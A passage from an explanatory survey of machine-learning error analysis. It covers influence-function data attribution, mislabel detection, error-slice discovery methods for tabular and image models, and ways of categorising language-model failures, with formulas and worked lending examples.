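Koh and Liang used the method to find the cause of errors in a logistic regression that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They had removed 20 children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test data. The influence scores revealed the cause, because for one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The cause wasn't clear from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child.

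Influential training examples needn't look like the case being predicted or have the same label. In another test, one of the training images that most helped a network recognize a fish was a picture of a dog.

### Why the formula fails for deep networks

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss has only one lowest point. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights meets this condition, but deep networks don't. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the resulting error to three causes:

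- A network retrained from scratch can reach a different solution from one that continues from its current parameters, which is the case the formula describes.
- Analysts usually add a *damping* term so that they can invert H, and this keeps the estimate close to the current parameters.
- Developers often stop training early, so a retrained network may differ partly because it trained for longer.

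Errors from the linear approximation and from approximately inverting H were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate how the network would change if it stopped fitting one case but kept its predictions close to the current ones. These estimates can help find suspicious cases, but they don't establish that a prediction would change if a case were removed and the network refitted.

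Training cases can be ranked differently even when their effects on a model are calculated exactly. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a logistic regression on clothing images, a model simple enough for them to compute the effects accurately. The ranking changed significantly when they measured the effect on the model's raw score for a class instead of on the loss. A ranking means little unless readers know which output was measured and what was done to the training case.

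### How accurate are the best methods?

The most accurate recent method, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), fixes every random choice in training, such as the order of the data, then works backwards through every training step to calculate how a small change in each case's weight would have altered the prediction. This gives the exact influence function for one training run without using H. The influence function is still a linear approximation, so it becomes less accurate as more data is removed.

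The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) measures how well a method predicts the effect of removing training data. Researchers retrain the model without various random subsets of the data and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means the predictions are no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, MAGIC scored 0.96 with 1% of the data removed, and earlier methods scored 0.25.

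MAGIC requires three to five times as much computation as training the model for each prediction it explains. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation with SPELL, which runs the backward calculation on combinations of predictions and estimates the individual scores from the results. With 100 backward runs for 500 predictions, SPELL kept about half of MAGIC's accuracy.

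Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found a more serious limit when they trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The quantities in MAGIC's backward calculation grew by nearly half a percent per step, and over 30,518 steps they became too large for the computer to represent in 45% of the scores. Capping them prevented this, but the scores then predicted the results of retraining hardly better than chance. MAGIC did work on short stretches of training.

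| Method and test | LDS |
|---|---|
| Earlier methods, CIFAR-10 (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 0.25 |
| MAGIC, CIFAR-10 (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 0.96 |
| MAGIC, CIFAR-10 (Chen and colleagues) | 0.91 |
| MAGIC, CIFAR-10 with 5% removed (Chen and colleagues) | 0.78 |
| MAGIC, fine-tuning a small language model (Chen and colleagues) | 0.995 |
| SPELL with a fifth of the backward runs, CIFAR-10 and the language model (Chen and colleagues) | 0.45 and 0.55 |
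| MAGIC, a language model's whole training run (Lee and colleagues) | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| MAGIC, 100 steps of training (Lee and colleagues) | 0.86 to 0.99 |

All these tests removed 1% of the data unless the table gives another figure, except that Lee and colleagues' short stretches used various subsets.

The accuracy of attribution scores also depends on the training settings. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that follows the training steps and accounts for AdamW, the usual algorithm for updating a network. They compared its scores with the true effect of leaving one case out of one step. For the same image network, the correlation was 0.09 at the highest learning rate and 0.79 at the lowest. The method uses a linear approximation that is less accurate for larger steps, and the errors build up over the rest of training.

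A high score in one run is weak evidence of a high score in the next. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed or other training settings, the rankings of individual blocks of text correlated at no more than 0.09 between runs. Patterns for whole types of data did hold across runs. After they removed all the worked examples of arithmetic, a model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. Claims that a type of training data mattered are therefore much safer than claims that a single example did.

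For language models, plain text search is still competitive with gradient-based attribution. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query, does better on some benchmarks and worse on others. None of these recent tests used tables like the lender's.

### Finding mislabelled data

The scores can be less accurate when they are used to find wrong labels, because they only have to put suspicious cases near the top of a list. One common score is *self-influence*, a training case's effect on the loss for that same case. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that mislabelled cases tend to score high because the rest of the data doesn't support their labels, so the model has to adjust to fit them.

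Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first found the flipped labels sooner than checking those with the highest loss first or checking in random order.

In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) instead looked for training cases that worsened the model's errors on test cases. They relabelled a fifth of the handwritten 9s in a dataset as 4s. At one threshold, the method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. At those rates, a person would check about 1,100 of the 11,791 images and find nearly all of them mislabelled. Mislabelled chest X-rays also tended to have higher influence scores than correctly labelled ones, but the two groups were less clearly separated.

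Both experiments used labels that researchers had flipped at random, but real errors may follow a pattern that the model can learn. A correct but unusual case can also score high. The 10 in the mean example has the largest influence whether it is a typing error or a true value, so someone has to check it before deleting it.

### The privacy cost

Showing real cases can expose the people in them. If the lender tells Ana she resembles a local applicant with a certain income, debt and job, she may recognize a neighbour even without a name. Karolczak and Stefanowski warn of *linkage attacks*, which match records to other data, and *membership inference*, which reveals whether someone's record was in the training data. Criticisms and highly influential cases probably carry the most risk, since unusual people are easier to identify.

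Karolczak and Stefanowski propose synthetic prototypes with *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what the lender publishes. This would suit typical cases, which many records support. It can't work for influential cases, because they are shown to reveal how much one record mattered. A lender would do better to show those only to its own staff.

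## Where does a model make its mistakes?

Koh and Liang used influence scores to explain why a model misclassified children, but somebody first had to notice that it was misclassifying them. *Error analysis* looks for such groups by comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes. Most of the methods in the earlier sections describe what a model does, whether or not it is right.

An *error slice* is a segment where the model's error rate is clearly above its overall rate. GADGET finds a different kind of segment, one where a feature has a different effect than it does elsewhere. A model could use debt the same way for everyone and still make most of its mistakes on the self-employed, perhaps because their recorded incomes are unreliable.

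Finding the segments where a model makes mistakes requires recorded outcomes. A lender knows which borrowers repaid, but it will never learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can therefore find segments where it approves too many bad loans much more easily than segments where it refuses too many good ones.

### Error trees and heatmaps

Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* describes two displays in the company's Responsible AI dashboard. For the *error heatmap*, the user picks one or two features, and the software divides the cases into a grid and colours each cell by its error rate. This suits people who already suspect certain features. For the *error tree*, the software trains a decision tree to separate the cases the model got wrong from those it got right, so nobody has to guess which features matter. Each node of the tree is a segment S, and the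 display shows its size and two measures:

$$\text{error rate}(S) = \frac{\text{errors in } S}{\text{cases in } S}, \qquad \text{error coverage}(S) = \frac{\text{errors in } S}{\text{all errors}}$$

*Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis* (Nushi, 2021) demonstrates both displays on census data, with a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. The model misclassifies 23.65% of people overall. The heatmap shows error rates of up to 83% among people with more education. The tree shows a rate of 96.77% among married people with more than 12 years of education and a capital gain above 4,401. A node of as few as 31 people, 30 of them misclassified, could produce that rate, so the node's size is worth checking as well as its colour.

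Nushi then looks for the cause. The data contain relatively few people with more than 12 years of education, and most of them earn over $50,000, while most other people do not. The model consisted of only three small trees, so it had probably learned little more than that low incomes are common.

### Which segment should the lender fix first?

Suppose the lender tests its model on 1,000 past loans and finds 100 errors. The error tree shows two segments that don't overlap.

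| Segment | Cases | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed people under 30 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 25% |
| Renters | 400 | 60 | 15% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 550 | 15 | 2.7% | 15% |

The better target depends on how much a fix could achieve. If the lender could bring either segment down to the overall error rate of 10%, it would avoid 20 errors, with the young self-employed falling from 25 to 5 or the renters from 60 to 40. If it could match the 2.7% rate for everyone else, it would avoid about 24 errors among the young self-employed and 49 among the renters.

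Which segment to fix first also depends on the type of fix. A loan officer who reviewed all 50 young self-employed cases could catch one error for every two files, compared with one for every six or seven among the renters. The lender should start with the small segment if it plans to use human review, and probably with the renters if it can retrain the model on better data. The small segment's error rate is also a reason to start there, regardless of totals. An error rate of 50% on a yes-or-no prediction is no better than a coin toss, and the people in that segment have reason to object even if there are only 50 of them.

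### Searching every combination of features

A tree puts each case in exactly one leaf, so it can miss an error slice that overlaps one it has already found. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, address this with Slice Finder, which can search overlapping combinations of feature values. It works as follows:

1. It groups numerical features into bands and checks every slice defined by one condition, such as "renter".
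2. It reports a slice if the model's loss there is significantly higher than on the rest of the data, and higher by a large enough margin.
3. It adds a second condition to each slice that it did not report, and checks the results in the same way.
4. It keeps adding conditions until it has found as many slices as the user wants.

The margin in the second step is the *effect size*, which measures the difference in loss relative to how much the loss varies:

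$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\bar{L}_S - \bar{L}_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

S' is all the data outside the slice, L̄ is the average loss and σ² is its variance. If every error counts as 1, the effect size is 1.05 for the young self-employed and 0.27 for the renters. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is large and 0.2 is small. Both differences are statistically significant, but with a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in several experiments, Slice Finder would report only the young self-employed and leave out the renters, who account for most of the errors.

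On census data, Slice Finder's combination search and a tree-based version both first reported a slice of 14,065 married people. The combination search then reported husbands and wives, which adds little. The tree had already split on marriage, so it went deeper and reported slices as small as five people. Chung and colleagues assumed in this comparison that every slice was statistically significant, which is implausible for a slice of five people.

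Slice Finder doesn't look inside a slice it has already reported. If it reported renters, it would never reach a smaller group of renters with a far higher error rate. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object to this and rank all slices by a single score instead:

$$\text{score}(S) = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar{e}_S}{\bar{e}} - 1\right) - (1 - \alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

Here ē_S is the average error in the slice, ē is the average error overall, n is the number of cases and |S| is the size of the slice. The first part raises the score for a high error rate, and the second lowers it for a small slice. With α = 0.95, the young self-employed score 2.85 and the renters 0.40. With α = 0.8, they score −0.6 and 0.1, which reverses the order, so choosing α means deciding which segment to fix first.

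SliceLine would return no slices at α = 0.5, the setting at which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe the two parts as balanced. It returns only slices with positive scores, and at α = 0.5 the formula reduces to −½ × (n/|S|) × (1 − error coverage). This can't be above zero because no slice contains more than all of the errors. Most of the experiments used α = 0.95.

SliceLine is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices without checking every combination of conditions. Adding a condition to a slice never increases its number of cases or errors, so once a slice is too small, the algorithm can skip every narrower version of it. The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the score of any narrower slice, so the algorithm can also skip those that can't beat the best ones found so far. Error rates can't be used this way because they can rise or fall with each added condition.

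SliceLine never took longer than 68 seconds on census data. On a dataset with 192 million rows, it searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes, partly because only 209 of about 76 million single-condition slices were large enough to keep. Strongly correlated features make skipping slices less effective, and Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions for such datasets.

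### Some slices look bad by chance

Suppose the lender's model has a true error rate of 10% for everyone, so there are no error slices to find. A slice of 50 cases should contain about 5 errors, but it has a 2.5% chance of containing 10 or more. If the lender checks 1,000 independent slices of this size, about 25 of them will show an error rate of 20% or higher. Slices in a real search overlap, so false alarms tend to cluster, with the same few errors appearing in several slices.

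Sagadeeva and Boehm seem too optimistic in considering false discoveries unlikely with SliceLine. They rely on its minimum slice size, its short list of top slices and people's inspection of that list. With 1,000 test cases the default minimum would be 32, so all 25 false slices would pass. Returning only the top slices doesn't help much either, because the luckiest results come first in any ranking. Inspection is also a weak check, because people can easily think of a reason why a model might fail on almost any group.

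A stricter significance test is a better safeguard. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests, so 5% becomes 0.005% for each of 1,000 slices. The test would then flag a slice of 50 cases only if it had at least 16 errors. It would still flag the young self-employed slice, which has 25, but it would miss a slice of that size with a true error rate of 25% about five times in six.

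The correction also requires the number of tests in advance, which an analyst exploring data interactively doesn't know. Chung and colleagues therefore use *α-investing*, which treats the accepted risk as a budget. Each test uses some of the budget, and each significant result adds some back. The method aims to keep false discoveries below a chosen share of all discoveries, however many tests there are. Slice Finder tests large slices with large effects first and risks the whole budget on each test, on the assumption that most of the real problems will appear early. *AutoSlicer* (2022) likewise combines a significance threshold with a minimum slice size.

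The simplest remedy is for the lender to search for slices in one half of its test cases and measure their error rates again in the other half. On average, the error rates of the 25 false slices will fall back to about 10%, and fewer than one of them is likely to reach 20% again. Rates for real error slices will usually fall somewhat too, because the search is more likely to pick out a slice with a real problem if chance has also raised its error rate. Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the search, and the second half becomes less useful as a check if the analyst repeatedly uses it to test new slices.

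### Finding error slices in images

*Slice discovery* for images tries to find groups of images that a model often gets wrong, even when those groups aren't labeled. Photographs don't come with columns such as "renter" or "under 30" to search by. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who have yet to be treated. A hospital can't search for that slice if nobody has recorded which X-rays show drains.

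Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, start by turning each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. They use networks such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions and gives an image and a matching phrase similar embeddings. Ordinary clustering would group images that look alike, whether or not the model got them right. Domino's clustering is *error-aware*, which means that it also considers the correct label and the model's prediction. The probability that an image belongs to slice S_j is proportional to

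$$P(S_j)\; P(z \mid S_j)\; \bigl[P(y \mid S_j)\, P(\hat{y} \mid S_j)\bigr]^{\gamma}$$

where z is the image's embedding, y is its label, ŷ is the model's prediction and γ sets how much the errors matter.

Suppose a model wrongly detects a bird in a photo of an empty sky. Two slices are equally common and have the same mix of labels. The photo's embedding fits the second slice twice as well, but the model predicted "bird" for 90% of the images in the first slice and only 10% in the second. With γ = 0, only appearance counts, and the photo has a 33% chance of belonging to the first slice. With γ = 1, the chance rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%. If γ is very large, the slices group images with the same kind of error, even if the images have nothing else in common.

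Domino then describes each slice in words. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted slices where they knew a model would fail, using photos, X-rays and recordings of brain activity with known attributes. Some slices were rare in the training data, some lacked a feature that usually accompanied the label, and some had many wrong labels. The researchers either trained a model on the data or simulated one that made more errors on the planted slice.

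Domino found the planted slice in 36% of 1,235 such tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photos, its top phrase named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of tests, depending on the kind of problem. Where the problem was a missing companion feature, as with the chest drains, a much simpler method that only sorted images by their label and the model's prediction was better than Domino at finding slices in photos.

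Domino missed almost two thirds of the slices, even though every test contained one. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give users a false sense of security, and that users should still test models on accurately labelled, representative data.

### Newer methods for images

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are meant to make the slices easier to understand. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) reverses Domino's order by describing the images before searching for slices. A GPT model proposes attributes, such as lighting or whether something blocks the view, and tags every image with a value for each. This turns the images into a table, which HiBug2 searches much as SliceLine does. For combinations of four attributes, the search was 510 times as fast as checking every combination.

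HiBug2 counts a slice as an error slice if the model's performance there is at least 0.2 below its average. On photos of five kinds of bear, it found 1,086 error slices for one classifier, 499 for CLIP and 384 for a third model. Many of these slices must overlap. Some are probably noise, because the search keeps slices with as few as 10 images. The first classifier was wrong about 22% of the time in a separate test, and at that rate an ordinary slice of 10 images would have about a 5% chance of qualifying as an error slice.

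Comparing models can help explain their mistakes. Chen and colleagues identified the worst-performing 10% of data slices for each of four object detectors, and these sets overlapped by 86% on average. For the three bear classifiers, the overlap was only 31%. The detectors seem to fail on images that are hard for any model, while the classifiers' errors probably have more to do with the data each one was trained on.

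*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) examines errors in concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts and then use them to predict the label. The method finds the concepts that most influenced the wrong predictions and groups the errors by their scores for those concepts. In one test, models added two handwritten digits, and the method revealed a group of errors in which the model had misclassified a 3 on the right as a 2.

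The table shows the average *precision at 10*, which is the share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching discovered slice that belong to the known slice. All three methods analysed the same concept bottleneck models.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
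| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

CB-SLICE had an advantage in these tests because its list of concepts included the attributes that defined the known error slices. For example, one known slice was waterbirds on land, and the list included the background. Its developers acknowledge that it may work less well when the concepts are incomplete, which is likely when nobody knows what is wrong with a model. It also groups only errors, so it doesn't give an error rate for each slice. On Waterbirds, the models classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly, so a person who saw only the errors could easily overestimate the background's effect.

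*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure a slice's *coherence*, meaning how much its images have in common, without slice labels. The measure links each image to those with the most similar embeddings and counts the links inside the slice. The paper's method, MCSD, looks for a slice with both a high loss and many internal links. On Domino's benchmark, MCSD reached a precision at 10 of 47% to 61%, depending on the kind of slice, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino.

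*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for errors on individual objects instead of whole images. Language and vision models generate descriptions of possible problems, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and a vision model scores how well each object fits each description. GH-ESD keeps a description if the model's errors become more common as the fit improves. Its precision at 10 for object detection was 0.73, against 0.63 for the best alternative, on a benchmark that took annotators 1,500 hours to label. That benchmark replaces all errors outside the known slices with correct answers, so it can't show how well the method works on ordinary, scattered errors. The trend test also has a multiple-search problem, because it looks at many small groups of objects, some possibly as small as five, and uses the steepest trend among them.

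### Do people draw the right conclusions from a slice?

With a method like Domino, somebody usually has to look at the images in a slice and work out what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people get this right. They trained a network to recognize objects in everyday photos and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They produced 20 slices with Domino, 20 with a similar method called PlaneSpot and 20 by picking the network's errors at random.

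The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, the participants looked at 20 images and described a group of images on which they thought the network did badly. They also marked the images that fitted their description and rated how hard it was to write. This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

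To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find other photos that might fit the description, then confirmed the matches by eye. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. Each check required at least 15 photos, which they found for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
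|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Standard error | 6.8 points | 7.9 points | 6.7 points |
| Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 hypotheses were correct. Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's wasn't. Participants found the slices from both methods easier to describe than random errors, so a slice can be easy to describe and still lead to a wrong hypothesis.

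The most important result is that, for Domino and PlaneSpot, coherence had almost no correlation with whether a hypothesis was correct (0.06). Johnson and colleagues measured coherence by the number of images that fitted the description. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from these two methods.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for errors and may pick out the failures within a group. Suppose the network misses 30% of all trains, including 30 of 100 trains photographed at night. A slice with 18 of those failures and two successes would make the network seem unable to recognize trains at night, although it does no worse on them than on other trains. This is a problem for MCSD, which measures coherence differently but explicitly searches for coherent slices with high losses.

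Participants also disagreed about what the slices showed. Three people described each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. For 30%, all three descriptions were different. If a company asks one engineer to interpret a slice, another engineer may therefore interpret it differently.

The study was small and used one network, everyday objects and students, so the exact percentages may not apply to radiologists or loan officers. It also left out 44 hypotheses because too few photos matched them, and some of these may concern rare groups where errors matter a great deal. But its main lesson, that people should check a hypothesis on new cases before acting on it, doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

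None of the four newer methods has had a comparable test in its main published experiments. Those experiments relied on benchmarks, example slices and, for HiBug2 and GH-ESD, improvements after retraining. HiBug2 avoids part of the problem because its tags already describe each slice and it calculates performance on every image with those tags, including the ones the model got right. It is still unknown whether people draw correct conclusions from a list of tags.

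### What to do about a confirmed error slice

Once an error slice has also appeared in fresh data, the next step is to find the cause. The model may have seen too few similar cases, the labels may be wrong, or the features may not contain the information it needs. CB-SLICE can help distinguish some of these causes. If the concept scores are wrong, the first stage of the model needs work. If they are right but the predicted label is wrong, the combination of concepts was probably rare in training. In CelebA, for example, the model made systematic errors on men with blond hair and no big nose. Only about 1.5% of the men had that combination, compared with about 22% of the women.

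More training data is the obvious remedy for mistakes on rare cases. When Chen and colleagues expanded their bear classifier's training data with 500 images from the worst slices that HiBug2 had found, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images instead raised it to 81.7%, so most of the gain came from having more data. Choosing images by slice mattered much more for an object detector, whose standard accuracy score rose from 0.651 to 0.683 with images from the worst slices and only to 0.655 with random ones.

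More data won't help if the features are the problem. If young self-employed people report their incomes in a way that the lender's form doesn't capture, another thousand applications on the same form will have the same problem. The lender would have to change the form, for instance by asking for two years of accounts.

Restricting the model's use is often the quickest option. The lender could send all young self-employed applicants to a loan officer, which would affect 5% of cases and could prevent up to a quarter of the errors. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company whose self-driving cars miss stop signs in snow. The company could collect more photos in snowy places or delay the launch there. If the hypothesis about snow is wrong, the company will have wasted its effort, and retraining on the new photos may make the model worse elsewhere. After any fix, the developers therefore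 need to measure the error rate again on new cases, inside and outside the slice.

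## How are the errors of language models sorted and explained?

Tools like SliceLine use a dataset's existing columns to find groups on which a model makes more errors, such as renters or people under 30. A language model's answers have no such columns, and sorting the questions by topic doesn't show what went wrong in the answers.

Suppose Ana asks the lender's chatbot what she would score if she repaid 3 of her debt, and whether that would get her the loan. She would score 40 − 2 × 12 = 16, which isn't enough. The chatbot replies that she would score 14 and doesn't say whether she would get the loan. The 14 could be an arithmetic error, or the chatbot may have misread the question, since 14 is the correct score for repaying 2.

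### Reading failures by hand

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, describe the usual manual practice, which comes from qualitative research. In *open coding*, someone who knows the subject reads *traces*, or records of users' interactions with the model, and writes free-form notes about anything that went wrong. In *axial coding*, the reader groups similar notes into categories and counts the failures in each. Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note only the first failure in each trace, because early mistakes often cause later ones. They recommend working from a pool of about 100 traces, reading at least 30 before accepting suggestions from an AI agent, and stopping when new traces no longer add or change categories.

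A random pool of 100 conversations has a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of all conversations. The failure counts can also mislead, because after the first 30 traces the agent looks for more examples of failures already on the list. To learn how common each failure is, a lender would need to count them in a separate random sample.

Researchers use a stricter version of this method. In *AgentRx* (2026), three annotators marked every failure in an initial set of AI agent traces, including failures the agent recovered from. They merged their notes into categories, then froze the definitions and applied them to the remaining traces.

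Reading traces is slow, but Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, advises against having a language model invent the error categories and recommends software that updates them as a person annotates. ErrorMap does have a language model invent the categories.

### How ErrorMap works

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, use a language model for the whole process:

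1. The model receives a question and a wrong answer, along with a reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models, if they exist.
2. It lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting the relevant text.
3. It picks out the first major error, summarizes it and gives it a short label in its own words.
4. It reads the labels in batches, proposes up to 25 categories and revises them as it sees more labels.
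5. It assigns each label to one category.
6. It repeats the last two steps within each category, which produces up to three layers.

One maths problem asked for all positive whole-number solutions of a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The three solutions are the orderings of 10, 10 and 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found all three in its working but gave only one as its final answer. ErrorMap labelled the error "Incomplete solution set", an example of leaving out something the question required.

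The fifth step uses only the labels, not the original answers. If the model misjudges an error in the third step, the failure will probably end up in the wrong category, and no later step corrects it.

### What ErrorAtlas found

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built ErrorAtlas, a set of error categories, by applying ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets. They sampled about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in total, and used the open model gpt-oss-120b to sort them into 17 main categories. The table shows the six most common categories, with their shares on all the datasets and on three difficult ones that test reasoning and knowledge (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH).

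| Category | All 35 datasets | Three difficult datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Specification misinterpretation | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | Under 1% |

Omissions were the most common type of error and occurred in 82 of the 83 models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found hardly any mention of omissions outside work on document retrieval, and therefore argue that researchers have neglected the problem.

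However, the ranking depends heavily on the choice of datasets. Fourteen of the 35 test whether models call software functions correctly, and eight are medical. On the three difficult datasets, omissions fall to fourth place.

Some omissions depend on a demanding reference answer. When asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug is for. ErrorMap recorded an omission because the reference answer also listed 13 inactive ingredients, such as talc. Those ingredients would matter to somebody with an allergy, but probably not to most people who ask.

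Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also report that about 44% of the errors on the three difficult datasets have little to do with reasoning. Half of these are computation errors, which many people would consider failures of the skill that a mathematics test measures.

### Are the labels accurate and stable?

To check the labels, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B. It accepted 89% of the individual analyses behind ErrorAtlas. They also had it choose between two categories for a failure, the assigned one and a random one, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is easy because guessing would score 50% and a random category rarely fits the failure about as well. They acknowledge that using language models to judge language models is somewhat circular, but argue that checking an analysis is usually easier than producing one.

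More reassuringly, ErrorMap's categories for GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro had shares similar to those in an earlier manual analysis.

Individual labels were less stable than the categories. When the researchers reworded the instructions and compared the old and new labels for 100 examples by hand, 25% of the new labels described a different error. The others differed only in scope or detail. Rerunning the whole process with reworded instructions and a larger sample recovered 88% of the categories. A rerun with a smaller model and half the original sample recovered only 9 of the 17 categories and produced none for factual errors.

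Other studies measure how often two raters agree, using *kappa*:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of cases and would be expected to agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6.

Agreement about errors varies greatly from task to task. In *CodeTracer* (2026), people traced failed coding tasks back to the step that caused the failure. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) had a panel of four language models label agents' errors and compared their labels with experts'. *CangjieBench* (2026) had two models sort failures in code written in Cangjie, a little-used programming language. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) tested whether an automated inspector agreed with other models and with native speakers of eleven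 languages about a particular type of reasoning failure.

| What the raters judged | Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of a code failure (*CangjieBench*) | Two models | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Whether an answer is correct (*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*) | Inspector against models and people | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Step that caused a failure (*CodeTracer*) | Two people | 0.73 |
| Type of error by an agent (*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies*) | Four models against experts | 0.68 |
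| Whether a failure is of one particular type (*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*) | Inspector against models and people | 0.05 to 0.35 |

Code failures are probably easier to sort because they often come with an error message. Near-perfect agreement between two models doesn't prove they are right, since both may make the same mistakes, but very low agreement is a clear warning. The inspector put 66.2% of failures in the disputed category, while native speakers put only 36.6% there.

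### Choosing the categories can decide the ranking

One reason for the disagreement is that half of those failures fitted more than one category. Suppose 100 of the chatbot's answers are wrong. In 30 it only leaves something out, in 20 it only miscalculates, and in 50 it does both. A reader who checks for omissions first will count 80 omissions and 20 miscalculations, while one who checks the arithmetic first will count 30 omissions and 70 miscalculations. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, swapping the order of two checks changed the most common category for 11 of 12 models. ErrorMap's rule of taking the first major error has a similar effect, since it makes errors that tend to come later in an answer look rarer than they are.

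The ranking also depends on how finely the analyst divides the errors. ErrorAtlas has separate categories for computation, counting and unit conversion. If merged, they would account for 14.9% of failures and rank second, just behind omissions. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single tool can often fix several categories. For example, letting a model run Python code helps with all three. A developer deciding what to fix would therefore do better to merge them, while a teacher writing practice questions might keep them separate.

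### Searching for failures that no benchmark contains

ErrorMap can sort only failures that someone has already collected. ProbeLLM (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes new questions to find more. It starts from benchmark questions that the model being tested gets wrong, then either moves to a new topic or makes small changes to an earlier question. The language model that writes the questions can search the web and run Python code to check reference answers.

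ProbeLLM decides where to search next by giving each earlier question v a score:

$$\text{score}(v) = \hat{p}(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here p̂(v) is the share of new questions based on v that the model got wrong, and N(v) is the number of times the search has built on v. N(u) is the same count for u, the question v came from, and β sets how much to favour questions with few attempts. Suppose N(u) is 12 and β is 0.5. A question about leap years has led to 6 failures in 10 attempts, and one about tax has led to 1 failure in 2. Their scores are 0.85 and 1.06, so ProbeLLM builds on the tax question next, even though its failure rate is lower.

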